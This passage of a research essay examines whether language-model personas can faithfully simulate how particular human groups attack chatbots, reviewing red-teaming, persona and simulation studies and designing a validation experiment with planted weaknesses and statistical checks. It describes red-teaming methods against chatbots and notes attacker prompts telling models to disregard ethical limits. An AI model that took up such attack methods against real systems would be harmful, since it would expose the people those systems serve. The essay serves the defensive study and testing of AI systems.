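Agents differ from people in how well they attack, which makes them hard to use as simulations of human attackers. In *Beyond Automation*, 20 penetration testers working without a language model averaged 26.75 points, with a median of 13, while an autonomous agent scored 76. One of the testers scored 158, the highest in the study. An accurate simulation of the group would usually have to perform much worse than the agent and occasionally far better.

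Agents also make different mistakes from humans. *AEGIS* (2026) examined where agents got stuck and compared their decisions with what a skilled human would typically have done. Cochise, the agent that Happe and Cito built, rejected possible attacks without trying them because a version number didn't match. It also kept working on unpromising weaknesses instead of exploring other machines. Each time it lost a connection, it repeated the same break-in instead of setting up a more stable connection. The paper relied on its authors' own judgement of what a human would have done, so the comparison identifies possible differences but doesn't measure them.

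GrammaTech, a security company, had human penetration testers and a model-based agent do the same simulated tasks. Its paper, *Comparing the Cognitive Vulnerabilities of Human and AI Based Penetration Testers*, lists 13 biases and related effects that the study covered, including the sunk cost fallacy (persisting because of effort already spent) and anchoring (relying too much on the first piece of information). The people and the agent differed in their biases and in how well they did the tasks. The agent showed stronger base-rate neglect than the people, paying attention to immediate signals and ignoring background probabilities.

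This study is close to the comparison needed to test the fidelity claim. But neither GrammaTech's account nor its abstract, *Comparing the Cognitive Vulnerabilities of Human Pen-Testers to an LLM*, gives sample sizes or statistics, so readers can't judge how large or reliable the differences were. GrammaTech also doesn't describe the agent as playing a particular person or group, so the study is better evidence about how agents attack by default than about how a persona prompt can change their attacks.

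Some of the differences came from how the agent perceived the task. People mostly looked at the visible web page and opened hidden sections only when they seemed useful, so the researchers could learn from what each person opened. This measurement did not work for the agent because it read the page's entire source code, including the hidden sections, as soon as the page loaded. A warning designed to interrupt people after a particular action also had no effect on the agent, which had read it before taking that action.

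A persona prompt could describe an impatient attacker who misses hidden details, but the agent would still receive those details. It would have to guess which ones such a person would miss and ignore them. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by showing the agent only what is visible on the screen and revealing the rest when it chooses to look.

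## Inherited strategy or stereotype: the arguments

A model that plays a dock worker may have learned how dock workers attack chatbots, or only how other people imagine they would. The resulting attacks can look alike, so a useful definition has to lead to different predictions for the two cases.

### Telling them apart

Here, a stereotype is what outsiders expect a group to do. Researchers can measure it by asking outsiders, as Wang and colleagues did for survey answers. A simulation has inherited a group's strategy if it reproduces the group's moves where outsiders have no expectation or a wrong one. If it matches the group only where outsiders would have guessed correctly, it reflects a stereotype.

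Some made-up figures for dock workers show the difference:

| | Real group | Outsiders' guess | Model without a persona | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open with a blunt request | 80% | 80% | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Give up after one refusal | 60% | 10% | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| After a success, repeat it with one detail changed | 50% | no opinion | 20% | 45% | 20% |

Both simulations reproduce the group's opening, but outsiders also predict it correctly, so the first row doesn't show whether the simulations reflect strategy or stereotype. In the second row, outsiders wrongly expect dock workers to be stubborn. Simulation A is close to the real group, while Simulation B repeats the outsiders' mistake. Outsiders have no expectation for the third row, where Simulation B matches the model's default behavior. Simulation A has inherited some of the group's strategy, while Simulation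 B combines a stereotype with the model's defaults.

The column for the model without a persona matters because a simulation can match the real group by accident. If the model repeated its successes half the time whatever persona it was given, Simulation A's 45 per cent would not be evidence that the model had learned anything about dock workers.

### The case for inheritance

The argument that models inherit strategies has four premises:

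1. Members of the group leave text that records how they attack.
2. Models learn the group's way of attacking from this text.
3. A persona prompt brings out what the model learned about that group.
4. What it brings out includes attack strategy, as well as vocabulary and opinions.

The first premise holds best for people who enter hacking competitions, many of whom publish write-ups of how they solved each challenge. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) collected 6,188 write-ups from 543 competitions to train attacking agents. The write-ups include commands people tried, how they fixed errors, and the final solution.

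But attackers seldom write down their failures in full. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that write-ups overrepresent successful attacks. *Cyber-Zero* turned its write-ups into complete attacks by having one model play the competitor and another simulate the computer's responses. Some of the failures in its training data are therefore a model's simulation of how a competitor fails.

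Attackers also can't write down everything they know. The security testers interviewed for *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) often described following their intuition. They had a mental picture of how software should behave and looked for anything that didn't fit, a skill they attributed to experience. If a tester can't fully explain why an error message looked promising, the write-up will leave out part of the reason.

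For most of the communities in the developer's table, the first premise fails for a simpler reason. Few retired dock workers, for example, have published accounts of attacking chatbots, and other people wrote much of the text that mentions dock workers.

The best evidence for the second premise comes from chess. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of chess programs, each trained on games by people within a narrow range of skill. Each program was best at predicting the moves of players near its own range. Even the worst combination, a program trained on strong club players predicting weak ones' moves, was right 46 per cent of the time, which equalled the best result two standard chess engines achieved at any skill level.

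So a model can learn how a particular group makes decisions, including its mistakes. But text about attacks is rarely as complete as a chess record, which contains every bad move labelled with the player's rating, and it seldom identifies the attacker's community.

Evidence for the third premise is weak. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, gave models 50 personas for a board game of world conquest. The models set priorities, such as how much to favour attacking the strongest player, rather than choosing moves directly. When they set these straight from the persona, the priorities varied little between personas. The priorities fitted the personas much better when the model first filled in a personality questionnaire and the researchers converted its answers into priorities by a fixed rule. The models evidently had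 some information about how such people would play, but the researchers' rule supplied part of the link between personality and moves.

Even a prompt that names a behaviour, such as "play safely", can fail to produce it, and a persona such as "retired dock worker" is much vaguer. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested personas such as "play aggressively" in the board game Ludo and found most effects weak and unreliable. Given a choice between capturing a piece and staying safe, a Haiku model from Anthropic captured 66 per cent of the time without a persona and 88 per cent when told to play safely.

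The fourth premise could fail even if the other three hold, because a prompt may change how an attack sounds without changing its strategy. The stay-at-home mother persona that Deng and colleagues tested is a likely example, since many of its attacks seem to have been the baseline's historical attacks with a mother added.

### The case against

The opposing argument is that one model simulates every group, with the same skills and the same tendency to avoid harm, so its own habits outweigh the differences between groups. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) provides some evidence from customer service. Simulated customers used polite phrases in 39.2 per cent of their messages, compared with 19.9 per cent for real people, and asked questions about twice as often. On both measures, the gap between simulated and real customers was larger than the gaps between groups of real people. If the same is true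 of attackers, a table of twenty simulated communities will mostly reflect the model's habits.

Balassone and colleagues gave agents the profiles of five threat groups. The agents showed a similar pattern, in that they left out targeted phishing emails and encrypted control channels with all five profiles.

Safety training may add another distortion. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had models play 800 fictional characters and used other models to score how well they stayed in character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with most of the drop between flawed but good characters (3.14) and selfish ones (2.71). Models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation and often replaced them with open aggression. In red-teaming, a simulated attacker might therefore insult a chatbot that a real attacker would try to trick.

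The drop is consistent across models but not large. Under the scoring formula, a single minor inconsistency can lower a score by up to 0.6 points, which is about the difference between the scores for paragons and villains. The study also measures fidelity to a written character, and that character could itself be a stereotype.

The argument from a single model is also too broad. *Maia-2* (2024) describes one chess model that takes players' ratings as an input and predicts moves at many skill levels. It predicts blunders better than the separate Maia programs did. So one model can simulate many groups if its training connects each group's label to that group's behaviour. Maia-2 was trained on games labelled with the players' ratings, but nobody has trained a chatbot on attacks labelled with groups such as "retired dock worker". The disagreement is about whether ordinary training text is enough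 to create such a connection.

### Three replies

Some people who accept that ordinary persona prompts are inadequate propose fine-tuning a model on a group's own logs. Maia is strong evidence that this can work when the logs are complete. *StudentSim* (2026) extends the idea to individuals by training each simulated student on one real learner's records and testing it on that learner's other records.

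Training on human behaviour in general isn't enough. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. On an index of similarity to people, human participants scored 92.7 out of 100 and the best simulator, a general-purpose model, scored 76.0. Four models specially trained to simulate users or behave like people scored 46.9 to 67.2. These four were mostly small and hadn't been trained on data from these customers, so the result doesn't show that training on the right group's logs would fail.

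Suitable logs of attackers are hard to find. Honeypots, decoy servers that record what intruders type, capture failures as well as successes, but they don't record which community an intruder belongs to. *GPT-2C* (2021) trained a small model on honeypot data with 36,445 different commands, but to interpret logs rather than to imitate intruders.

Another proposal is to build personas from interviews. Park and colleagues' interview-based agents did well on surveys, but nobody appears to have tested such agents as attackers. More detail can also help a persona match the typical person with that profile without helping it match the real individual. Suchecki and Florès used people's answers to estimate the typical answer for each profile of 31 facts. GPT-5-mini's answers correlated at 0.55 with these typical answers but at only 0.26 with the real people's own answers.

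Interviews about how people attack might work better than interviews about their lives. In *Understanding Hackers' Work*, follow-up questions got testers to explain more of what they meant by intuition, so people can put some unwritten skill into words. But the developer would still have to recruit the people it wants to simulate.

The third proposal is to use base models, which haven't had instruction tuning. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) provides by far the best evidence for it. The study compared 120 base models with tuned versions of the same models on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. The people were playing against language models, mostly without knowing it. The base model predicted their decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

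However, the tuned models were better at predicting the first round:

| Game | Round 1: base model better | Round 1: tuned model better | Later rounds: base model better | Later rounds: tuned model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 | 61 | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 | 39 | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 | 30 | 31 | 8 |

The researchers think tuning teaches models how people ought to behave. This helps with simple decisions but hurts once people begin to retaliate or return favours. Even when the prompt described a naive, expert, fair, selfish or emotional player, the base model still won between 94 and 96 per cent of comparisons against the tuned models.

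This is a good reason to try base models for long attacks, but the study tested predictions of people's yes-or-no choices. An attacker has to invent its own moves, and base models don't reliably follow instructions to do so. The study is also about people in general, so it can't show whether a base model has learned how dock workers differ from teachers.

### Right at first, wrong after a refusal

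An ordinary assistant might therefore open an attack as a group would but later respond to refusals quite differently. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) studied a similar situation, using real ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot had challenged or endorsed a belief of the user's. Huang compared the user's next message with a simulated one.

Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5 per cent of the chatbot's challenges and 8.2 per cent of its endorsements. A simulator based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1 per cent of each. It reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right. After a challenge, it pushed back 21 per cent of the time when a judge model rated the chatbot correct and 49 per cent when the judge rated the chatbot wrong. It sometimes argued against the belief of the user it was playing.

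The size of the failure is uncertain because the simulator often answered a challenge with "I meant...", and counting some of these replies as pushback would reduce the gap between its sensitivity and people's from 12 percentage points to between 5 and 8. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did better, reacting to a challenge about as much as people did, although they pushed back two to three times as often overall. Showing Luna real replies from similar conversations brought its overall pushback rate closer to people's but didn't make it more sensitive to a challenge.

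A simulation that matches only a group's opening messages has inherited at most the way the group starts an attack. That may be enough for testing single messages, but errors in predicting how people respond to refusals compound quickly. Suppose real dock workers give up after 70 per cent of refusals and simulated ones after 10 per cent. If a weakness appears only after three refusals, 0.3³ or about 3 per cent of the real dock workers will reach it, compared with 0.9³ or about 73 per cent of the simulated ones. A developer relying on the simulation would greatly overestimate how many dock workers will find the weakness.

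### A stereotype that happens to be true

Sometimes a group behaves as outsiders expect. If most dock workers do open with a blunt request, a simulation that does the same is correct and shouldn't be marked down for matching a stereotype. But the match isn't evidence that the simulation inherited the dock workers' strategy, because a simulation based only on the stereotype would have produced it too.

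Strategy and stereotype lead to different behavior when circumstances change. If the chatbot begins to ignore blunt requests, a simulation that has learned the group's strategy should change its approach when the group does, while one that has learned only that "dock workers are blunt" may keep making blunt requests. Researchers can look for this difference by changing the target, or by examining later moves that outsiders have no opinion about.

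They can also check the size of the effect, since outsiders may guess a tendency correctly but exaggerate it. In Rastogi and colleagues' study, the Indian students produced relatively more attacks about religion than the African students did. An outsider might well have guessed that, but would be less likely to guess that half of the prompts from Punjab had no cultural reference.

### The novice who knows too much

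A model simulating a beginner may use a beginner's vocabulary but still perform like an expert. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave six models a reading test and asked them to answer like a Norwegian ten- or eleven-year-old who might make mistakes. Real pupils got 69 per cent of the answers right, while the models got between 96 and 99 per cent. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any model did. The researchers narrowed the gap by limiting how many facts from the text the model could use to answer.

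Conversation seems to make the problem worse. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated pupils instructed to hold particular misconceptions while a teacher questioned them. When the pupils departed from their instructions, they usually showed too much knowledge. The researchers then repeated the teachers' questions that had led to these lapses. In a subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat showed too much skill 62 per cent of the time when given only the question, and 70 to 90 per cent when also given an earlier conversation.

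Balog and Bakken found that more capable models simulated pupils less realistically, while Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally made fewer lapses. The instructions may explain the disagreement. A strong model can follow a list of specific misconceptions, but "act like a fifth-grader" doesn't specify which questions to get wrong.

A model can play badly without losing information about the game. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined the chess model Maia-2 in positions where it blunders at a low skill setting and finds the best move at a high one. Its internal state contained almost the same information about threats and other chess concepts at every setting. Retraining only the last layer, which turns this information into a move, raised the share of best moves at the lowest levels from 14 to 83 per cent. Maia-2 can imitate weak players because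 it learned from their games when not to use the information it has. An ordinary chatbot has had no comparable training in imitating novice attackers.

A simulated teenager who misspells every word but immediately uses a technique from the research literature writes like a novice but uses the model's strategy. One of Kim and colleagues' Korean participants did look up academic techniques, so one such teenager doesn't prove that the simulation is bad. But if nearly all the simulated teenagers use such techniques, the skill almost certainly comes from the model.

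### Where fidelity is unnecessary

Someone who only wants to find faults can reasonably ignore most of this. If a crude caricature of a dock worker gets a chatbot to reveal a private address, the developer should fix the fault, even though no dock worker would have written the message. A simulated novice who attacks like an expert is even an advantage, since it will probably find more faults. On this view, developers should judge personas by the faults they find that other methods miss at the same cost, and comparing personas with real people is a waste of money.

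This holds for the faults a simulation finds, but not for those it misses. If simulated deaf teenagers find no faults, the developer can't conclude that real ones would also find none, unless the simulated teenagers search as real ones do.

The same limit applies to claims that personas represent real groups. A developer can truthfully report that it used 17 personas and found 40 faults. But if it labels a row of its results "deaf teenagers", it is making a claim about real deaf teenagers, which the number of faults can't support.

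Simulations used for forecasting also need to match how real people behave. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers were too cooperative. When the customer-service agent made a mistake, they tended to change their approach quietly, while real people pushed back. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones, so a developer who relied on the simulation would have overestimated the agent's performance.

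The hardest case is deciding which faults to fix first, because this can look like part of fault-finding. Suppose faults A and B are real and equally harmful. Of 100 simulated dock workers, 40 find A and 5 find B, while of 100 real ones, 2 would find A and 30 would find B. If the developer can fix both faults this week, the difference doesn't matter. If it can fix only one, the simulation will lead it to choose the wrong one. The instructions can also distort the order. Feffer and colleagues argue that instructions limit which harms an exercise can uncover, so the organisers design its coverage of risks rather than discover it. A developer who asks simulated dock workers mainly about fraud will find mostly fraud, whatever real dock workers would have tried.

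## How fidelity would be validated

A study could show whether a model reproduces how two particular groups search for attacks if it compared real members of both groups with simulations of them working under the same conditions, and included enough people to tell a real difference from chance. Researchers who simulate people for other purposes rarely check their simulations this thoroughly.

### How researchers check simulations now

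*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg) reviews 35 studies in which language models played people who interact, for example on an imitation social network. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people whether the behaviour looked believable, and 22 used such checks as their main evidence. Some researchers had a language model judge whether a language model's output was realistic.

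The more objective checks often measured the wrong thing. A researcher might simulate social media to learn how an algorithm affects what people share, then check only whether the simulated posts read like real ones. The equivalent mistake in red-teaming would be to check only that a simulated dock worker sounds like a real one. Larooij and Törnberg argue that a check should match the purpose of the simulation, use human data or an experiment registered in advance, and cover several runs. An earlier version of their review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), found that most of the studies relied on a single run and that none properly tested how much the results depended on the settings.

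Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They think simulations are already good enough for pilot studies and exploring ideas, where a false lead does little harm. But they had not seen anyone register a simulation's predictions before collecting the human data. Only three of the studies they reviewed tested simulations on data that couldn't have been in the model's training set, and only one compared the model's predictions with people's predictions of the same results. Comparing with people's predictions is especially useful for testing the fidelity claim, because a simulation of dock workers should predict their behavior better than an outsider can.

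### A study of dock workers and teachers

Suppose a researcher recruits retired dock workers and teachers to attack a test chatbot. The chatbot has ten planted weaknesses, each exposing a different invented record, such as a made-up customer's address. The researcher can then see from the log which weaknesses each person found, and nobody has to judge whether an attack worked. Participants also don't have to coax abuse out of the chatbot, but the results may not apply to attacks that aim for hate speech or dangerous advice.

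Before the session, each participant fills in a questionnaire about their background. The researcher turns each person's answers into a persona prompt, so that every participant has a matching simulation. The questionnaire shouldn't ask how the person would attack a chatbot, since the study is testing whether the model can predict this.

People and simulations should get the same instructions, because wording alone can change how often attacks succeed. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for people usually begin with the aim of the exercise and often include rules about what not to do, while instructions for models usually begin by assigning a role and often tell the model to disregard ethical limits. If the simulated dock workers were told to ignore ethics and the real ones were not, any difference between them could come from that instruction. For the simulation, the researcher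 should add only the persona and whatever the software needs, and should publish the full text.

Giving people and the simulation the same amount of time is harder, because a model can write hundreds of messages while a person writes ten. Participants in Kim and colleagues' Korean study averaged about 27 turns in 45 minutes, or one every 100 seconds, so the researcher could show the simulation a clock that advances 100 seconds with each message. Both should be free to stop early, and people should receive full pay if they do, so that the log records when they lose interest rather than when they have earned their fee.

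The simulation should also receive only the feedback a person gets, which is the chatbot's reply, and not the score that many automated attackers receive after every attempt. After each attempt, both the person and the simulation should record whether it appeared to work, as Kim and colleagues' participants did, because what an attacker does next depends on whether they believe they have succeeded.

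Some participants will succeed on their first message and may never face a refusal. The researcher could therefore have the chatbot refuse the first message from a randomly chosen half of the participants, whatever they write, and do the same to their simulations. This would give an unbiased sample of how each group responds to a refusal, including the people whose first message would otherwise have worked.

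Before collecting data, the researcher should register the strategy categories, the main measures, the rules for excluding participants and the result that would count as success. If the researcher wants to try several persona prompts and keep the best, they should choose it using half of the participants and test it on the other half. Otherwise, the chosen prompt may have scored best by chance.

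### What to compare the simulation with

A small distance between simulated and real dock workers isn't enough to show that the model knows anything about dock workers. The researcher also needs to know how close other attackers come:

| Comparison | What it would mean if it came as close to the dock workers as the simulation did |
|---|---|
| The model without a persona | The persona adds nothing to the model's default behaviour |
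| The model with personas shuffled between the groups | The descriptions carry no useful information about dock workers |
| Outsiders asked to attack as a dock worker would | The simulation may be no more than a stereotype |
| The real teachers | Another human group would do just as well |

The researcher can also shuffle descriptions within a group, comparing each dock worker with the simulation built from their own description and with one built from another dock worker's. If the second is just as close, the model may reflect dock workers in general, but it captures nothing specific to the individual.

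The outsiders should be different people from the teachers who attack as themselves. Someone who has just spent 45 minutes attacking a chatbot in their own way would probably reuse much of that approach when asked to imitate a dock worker.

A second sample of real dock workers shows how close we could expect a perfect simulation to come, as in Kumagae and Kaneko's coverage gap. In their main comparison, they also keep the human and simulated samples the same size, because a larger simulated sample is more likely to contain someone close to any given person, even if the simulation hasn't improved.

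### What to measure

The simplest measure is the total variation distance between the distributions of strategies that people and simulations use. Researchers can calculate it for opening moves alone and for all attempts.

For later moves, the researcher needs to compare people and simulations in the same situation. Suppose that after a plain request is refused, 50 per cent of real dock workers stop, 30 per cent rephrase it and 20 per cent switch strategy. Among simulated dock workers, 10 per cent stop, 30 per cent rephrase and 60 per cent switch. The distance in this situation is 0.40. The researcher would repeat the calculation for each common situation and average the results, giving more weight to situations that people reach more often. Few people will still be attacking after five refusals, so estimates for late moves will be rough.

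The researcher should also check whether the simulated groups differ in the same direction as the real ones, and by a similar amount. If real dock workers use more plain requests than real teachers, but simulated dock workers use fewer than simulated teachers, the simulation is misleading even if the two differences are the same size.

The researcher can measure variety within a group by calculating how often two randomly chosen members use different strategies. For a fuller measure, the researcher could treat each real or simulated person's whole log as a single point, as Kumagae and Kaneko do with survey answers, and calculate distances in both directions. The distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one shows which people the simulation misses. The distance from each simulated person to the nearest real one shows whether the simulation includes attackers unlike anyone real.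 One Llama model in their study had distances of 1.28 and 0.72 respectively on the World Values Survey, where 1 is the human level. Its simulated respondents were close to some real people, but other real people had no close counterpart.

Many developers care most about which weaknesses people find and the simulation misses. This measure also needs a human benchmark. If 100 dock workers find eight of the ten weaknesses and the simulation finds six of those eight, it has missed two. But if a second group of 100 dock workers finds only seven of the eight, one of the simulation's misses may be due to chance. The simulation and each group of workers should have the same number of attempts, since a simulation with a million attempts could find all ten weaknesses without searching like a dock worker.

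### A worked example

These figures are invented. They show the share of attempts that used each strategy:

| | Plain request | Role-play | Persuasion | Context setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real dock workers (humans A) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Real teachers (humans B) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Simulated dock workers (simulated A) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulated teachers (simulated B) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

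The real groups differ by 10 points on plain requests and 10 on persuasion, so the distance between them is ½ (0.10 + 0 + 0.10 + 0) = 0.10. The simulated groups differ by 40 points on each of these strategies, so the distance is 0.40. The model correctly shows dock workers making more plain requests and teachers using more persuasion, but the difference is four times as large as in the real groups.

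The simulated dock workers are at a distance of 0.25 from the real dock workers, while the real teachers are at a distance of 0.10 from them. A developer who had recruited teachers but no dock workers would therefore get a more accurate picture of how dock workers attack by assuming that the two groups attack alike than by simulating dock workers.

The simulation would still pass a weaker test that checks only whether each simulated group is closer to its own human group than to the other. Simulated A is closer to humans A (0.25) than to humans B (0.30), and simulated B is closer to humans B (0.35) than to humans A (0.45).

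Removing the exaggeration wouldn't solve the problem either. If the researcher shrinks the simulated difference to the correct size but keeps the average of the two simulated groups, simulated A becomes 0.45, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.05, which is still 0.25 from humans A. Both simulations share the remaining error. For example, both use role-play in 10 per cent of attempts, while both real groups use it in 30 per cent. A researcher who looks only at differences between groups would miss this error because it cancels out.

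The simulated groups also use less varied strategies. Two randomly chosen attempts by real dock workers use different strategies 70 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for simulated dock workers. For teachers, the figures are 72 per cent for the real group and 52.5 per cent for the simulated one.

### How much distance to expect by chance

Two samples from the same group will almost never have exactly the same mix of strategies. If pₖ is the share of attempts that use strategy k, and each sample contains n independent attempts, the average distance between the samples is roughly

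chance distance ≈ (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂)) + …) ÷ √(πn)

For humans A, the sum in the numerator is 1.65, so the distance expected by chance (the noise floor) is about 0.93 ÷ √n. Two samples of 100 attempts each would differ by about 0.09, and two samples of 2,500 by about 0.02.

In the worked example, the true distance between dock workers and teachers is 0.10, and 100 attempts from each group would be far too few to establish that the groups differ. Samples that small would also exaggerate the difference, because chance increases the total variation distance on average, in this case to about 0.15. A distance of 0.40 from a very large simulated sample would then look less than three times too large, instead of four times. A small human study can therefore make a caricature look milder than it is.

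The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they usually aren't. Someone who has just succeeded with role-play is likely to try it again. If each person makes m attempts, and any two attempts by the same person have a correlation of r, then n attempts contain only as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, which is also an invented figure, the same 2,500 attempts can be worth very different amounts:

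| People | Attempts each | Equivalent independent attempts | Chance distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 33 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 25 | 305 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 5 | 1,136 | 0.03 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 0.02 |

Collecting more attempts from the same people soon stops helping. Even if each of the 100 people made a million attempts, the chance distance would stay at about 0.05. To detect a difference of 0.10 with any confidence, the researcher would want about 500 people in each group. At the $38 that Kim and colleagues paid each participant, 1,000 people would cost $38,000, not including the cost of the outsiders and the staff.

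The researcher can estimate how large a distance chance alone would produce without knowing the correlation. They pool the two human groups, randomly reassign each person, with all of that person's attempts, to one group or the other, and recalculate the distance. They repeat these last two steps several thousand times. Reassigning individual attempts instead would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent.

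Simulated attempts have the same problem, because attempts from one persona prompt tend to be alike. If every simulation uses the same model, adding personas won't show whether another model would give a different answer.

### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

A developer might be able to recruit 100 dock workers but not 500. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that combines a small set of real measurements with a large set of model predictions. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies this method to research on people, treating human participants as the gold standard and model predictions as extra observations that may or may not be informative.

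The method needs simulations of the people who took part, as well as simulations of many others who didn't:

corrected average = average of the people + λ × (average of the other simulations − average of the simulations of those people)

Suppose 60 of 100 real dock workers give up after one refusal, but only 20 of their simulated counterparts do. The model therefore makes dock workers far too persistent. The developer also simulates 10,000 other dock workers, and 25 per cent of them give up. With λ set to 1, the corrected estimate of the share who give up is 60 + (25 − 20) = 65 per cent.

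The model's general error cancels out because it affects both simulated averages, leaving only a small adjustment for the mix of people in the sample. The model predicts that the 100 participants are slightly less likely to give up than dock workers in general, so the corrected figure is higher than 60.

The correction doesn't require the model to be accurate, but the descriptions of the 10,000 others must come from the same population as the 100 participants. Such descriptions may not be available for a hard-to-reach group. The model also can't have trained on the participants' results, because its error would then be smaller for them than for everyone else.

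The saving depends on how well the simulations predict differences between individuals. With the best choice of λ and a very large number of simulations, n people are worth n ÷ (1 − r²) people, where r is now the correlation between people's results and those of their simulations:

| Correlation | What 100 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 104 people |
| 0.50 | 133 people |
| 0.80 | 278 people |

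Peng and colleagues' digital twins had an average correlation of about 0.20. If simulated attackers did no better, thousands of them would be as useful as four extra dock workers.

Studies of real data have also found that model predictions only slightly reduce the need for human data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which made the human sample as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. In another study, which used 100 human responses from each of two large surveys, the gain was at most 14 per cent. The paper also raises the possibility that researchers who have collected enough human data to estimate a model's error would be just as happy using the human data alone. This is probably true for many studies of attackers.

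With very few people, the correction can make an estimate worse. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) choose λ from the data, so that poor predictions receive little weight, and call this "essentially never worse" than using people alone. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that this fails in small samples, because λ has to be estimated from the same few people. For data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation is above 1 ÷ √(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 people. At a correlation of 0.20, the researcher needs more than 27 people to gain anything. A safer version, which uses separate halves of the sample to choose λ and to estimate the average, needs more than 54.

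A correction for dock workers also doesn't work for deaf teenagers. The developer in the earlier example has no human data for seventeen communities, and so can't correct the simulations of them. The method corrects only averages, such as the share of people who give up. It can't turn a simulated attack into one that a dock worker would have thought of, or reveal a weakness that every simulation missed.

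### Memorised attacks and changing models

A model may match human results because its training data included them. Kim and colleagues' paper, for example, describes the participants' strategies and prints some of their prompts. A model trained on the paper could reproduce that group's attacks without being able to simulate any other group.

Developers seldom publish their training data, and a researcher usually can't check whether a particular text was in it, so the safest approach is to use a new target, run the simulations before releasing any human data, and register the simulated results.

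*This human study did not involve human subjects* describes another approach, which doesn't require a test the model hasn't read. The researcher defines a complete set of situations in advance, then tests a random sample of them. For example, five kinds of record to steal, four versions of the chatbot and three styles of refusal would give 60 situations. Testing a random 15 would give a fair estimate of the simulation's accuracy, but only for those 60. The estimate would be fair even if the model had memorised some of the situations, because the sample would contain memorised ones in about the same proportion as the full set.

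A validated simulation can also change when the developer updates the underlying model. Anthis and colleagues describe how different models did on the same collection of survey experiments, using a measure adjusted for sampling error. GPT-4 scored 91 per cent, GPT-3.5 scored 82, and two versions of GPT-3 scored 25 and −9. Ordinary people who guessed the results scored 84. A result for one model is therefore poor evidence about another. Newer models did better in this case, but Gao and colleagues found that a model's choices in the 11–20 game could shift within six months without becoming humanlike.

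Researchers should record the exact model and settings, and keep some of the human logs private. When a new model comes out, they can run the same simulations and compare the results with the private logs, which costs little because they don't have to recruit people again. The human data will also eventually go out of date, since dock workers may start using a new kind of attack once it becomes widely known.

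### Errors in coding the attacks

The planted records make it easy to tell whether an attack worked, but someone still has to sort the attacks into strategies. Coders should not know which attacks are simulated, because their expectations may bias the sorting. Hiding the source is difficult, because simulated messages tend to be longer, politer and more articulate than human ones, as Larooij and Törnberg note. The researcher can at least ask coders to guess the source of each attack after they have coded it, and can then report how often they were right.

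Coding errors can change a result even when they are random. Suppose coders choose the right category 85 per cent of the time and otherwise pick one of the other three at random. In the worked example, the measured distance between the human groups would shrink from 0.10 to 0.08. If coders made the same errors with simulated attacks, the distance between the simulated groups would shrink from 0.40 to 0.32, which is still four times the human distance. But if they coded the simulated attacks perfectly because those are tidier, the simulated distance would stay at 0.40 and appear to be five times the human distance.

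Many researchers now use language models for the coding. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight leading journals and found 50 tasks in which researchers used a language model to measure a social concept, nearly always by labelling text. Those researchers reported no check for eight of the tasks and only one kind of check for 28 others, usually a comparison with labels from people or another program. In 29 tasks, they identified the concept only by a word or short phrase. An instruction to look for "persuasion", for example, doesn't specify whether begging counts.

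Highly accurate labels can still produce an unsound result. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a test by Egami and colleagues in which labels were 90 per cent accurate, but an estimate based on them was off by about 30 per cent. The estimate's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. This can happen when errors are more common in one group than another, for example if a model misreads dock workers' slang.

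Prediction-powered inference is more promising for labeling attacks than for simulating people, because models usually predict how a person would label a text much better than they predict what a person will do. The researcher could have people label a random sample of 500 attacks, have a model label all of them, and use the 500 that both labeled to correct the model's totals.

The researcher also needs a rule for handling refusals by the attacker model. Desai and colleagues found that some researchers discarded text that triggered a content filter, while others repeated a question until the model gave a usable answer. In a study of attackers, either choice could distort the results. A model's refusal to play a dock worker doesn't mean that the simulated dock worker has given up searching for an attack, so the researcher should count these refusals separately and report them for each group.

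### Consent and distress

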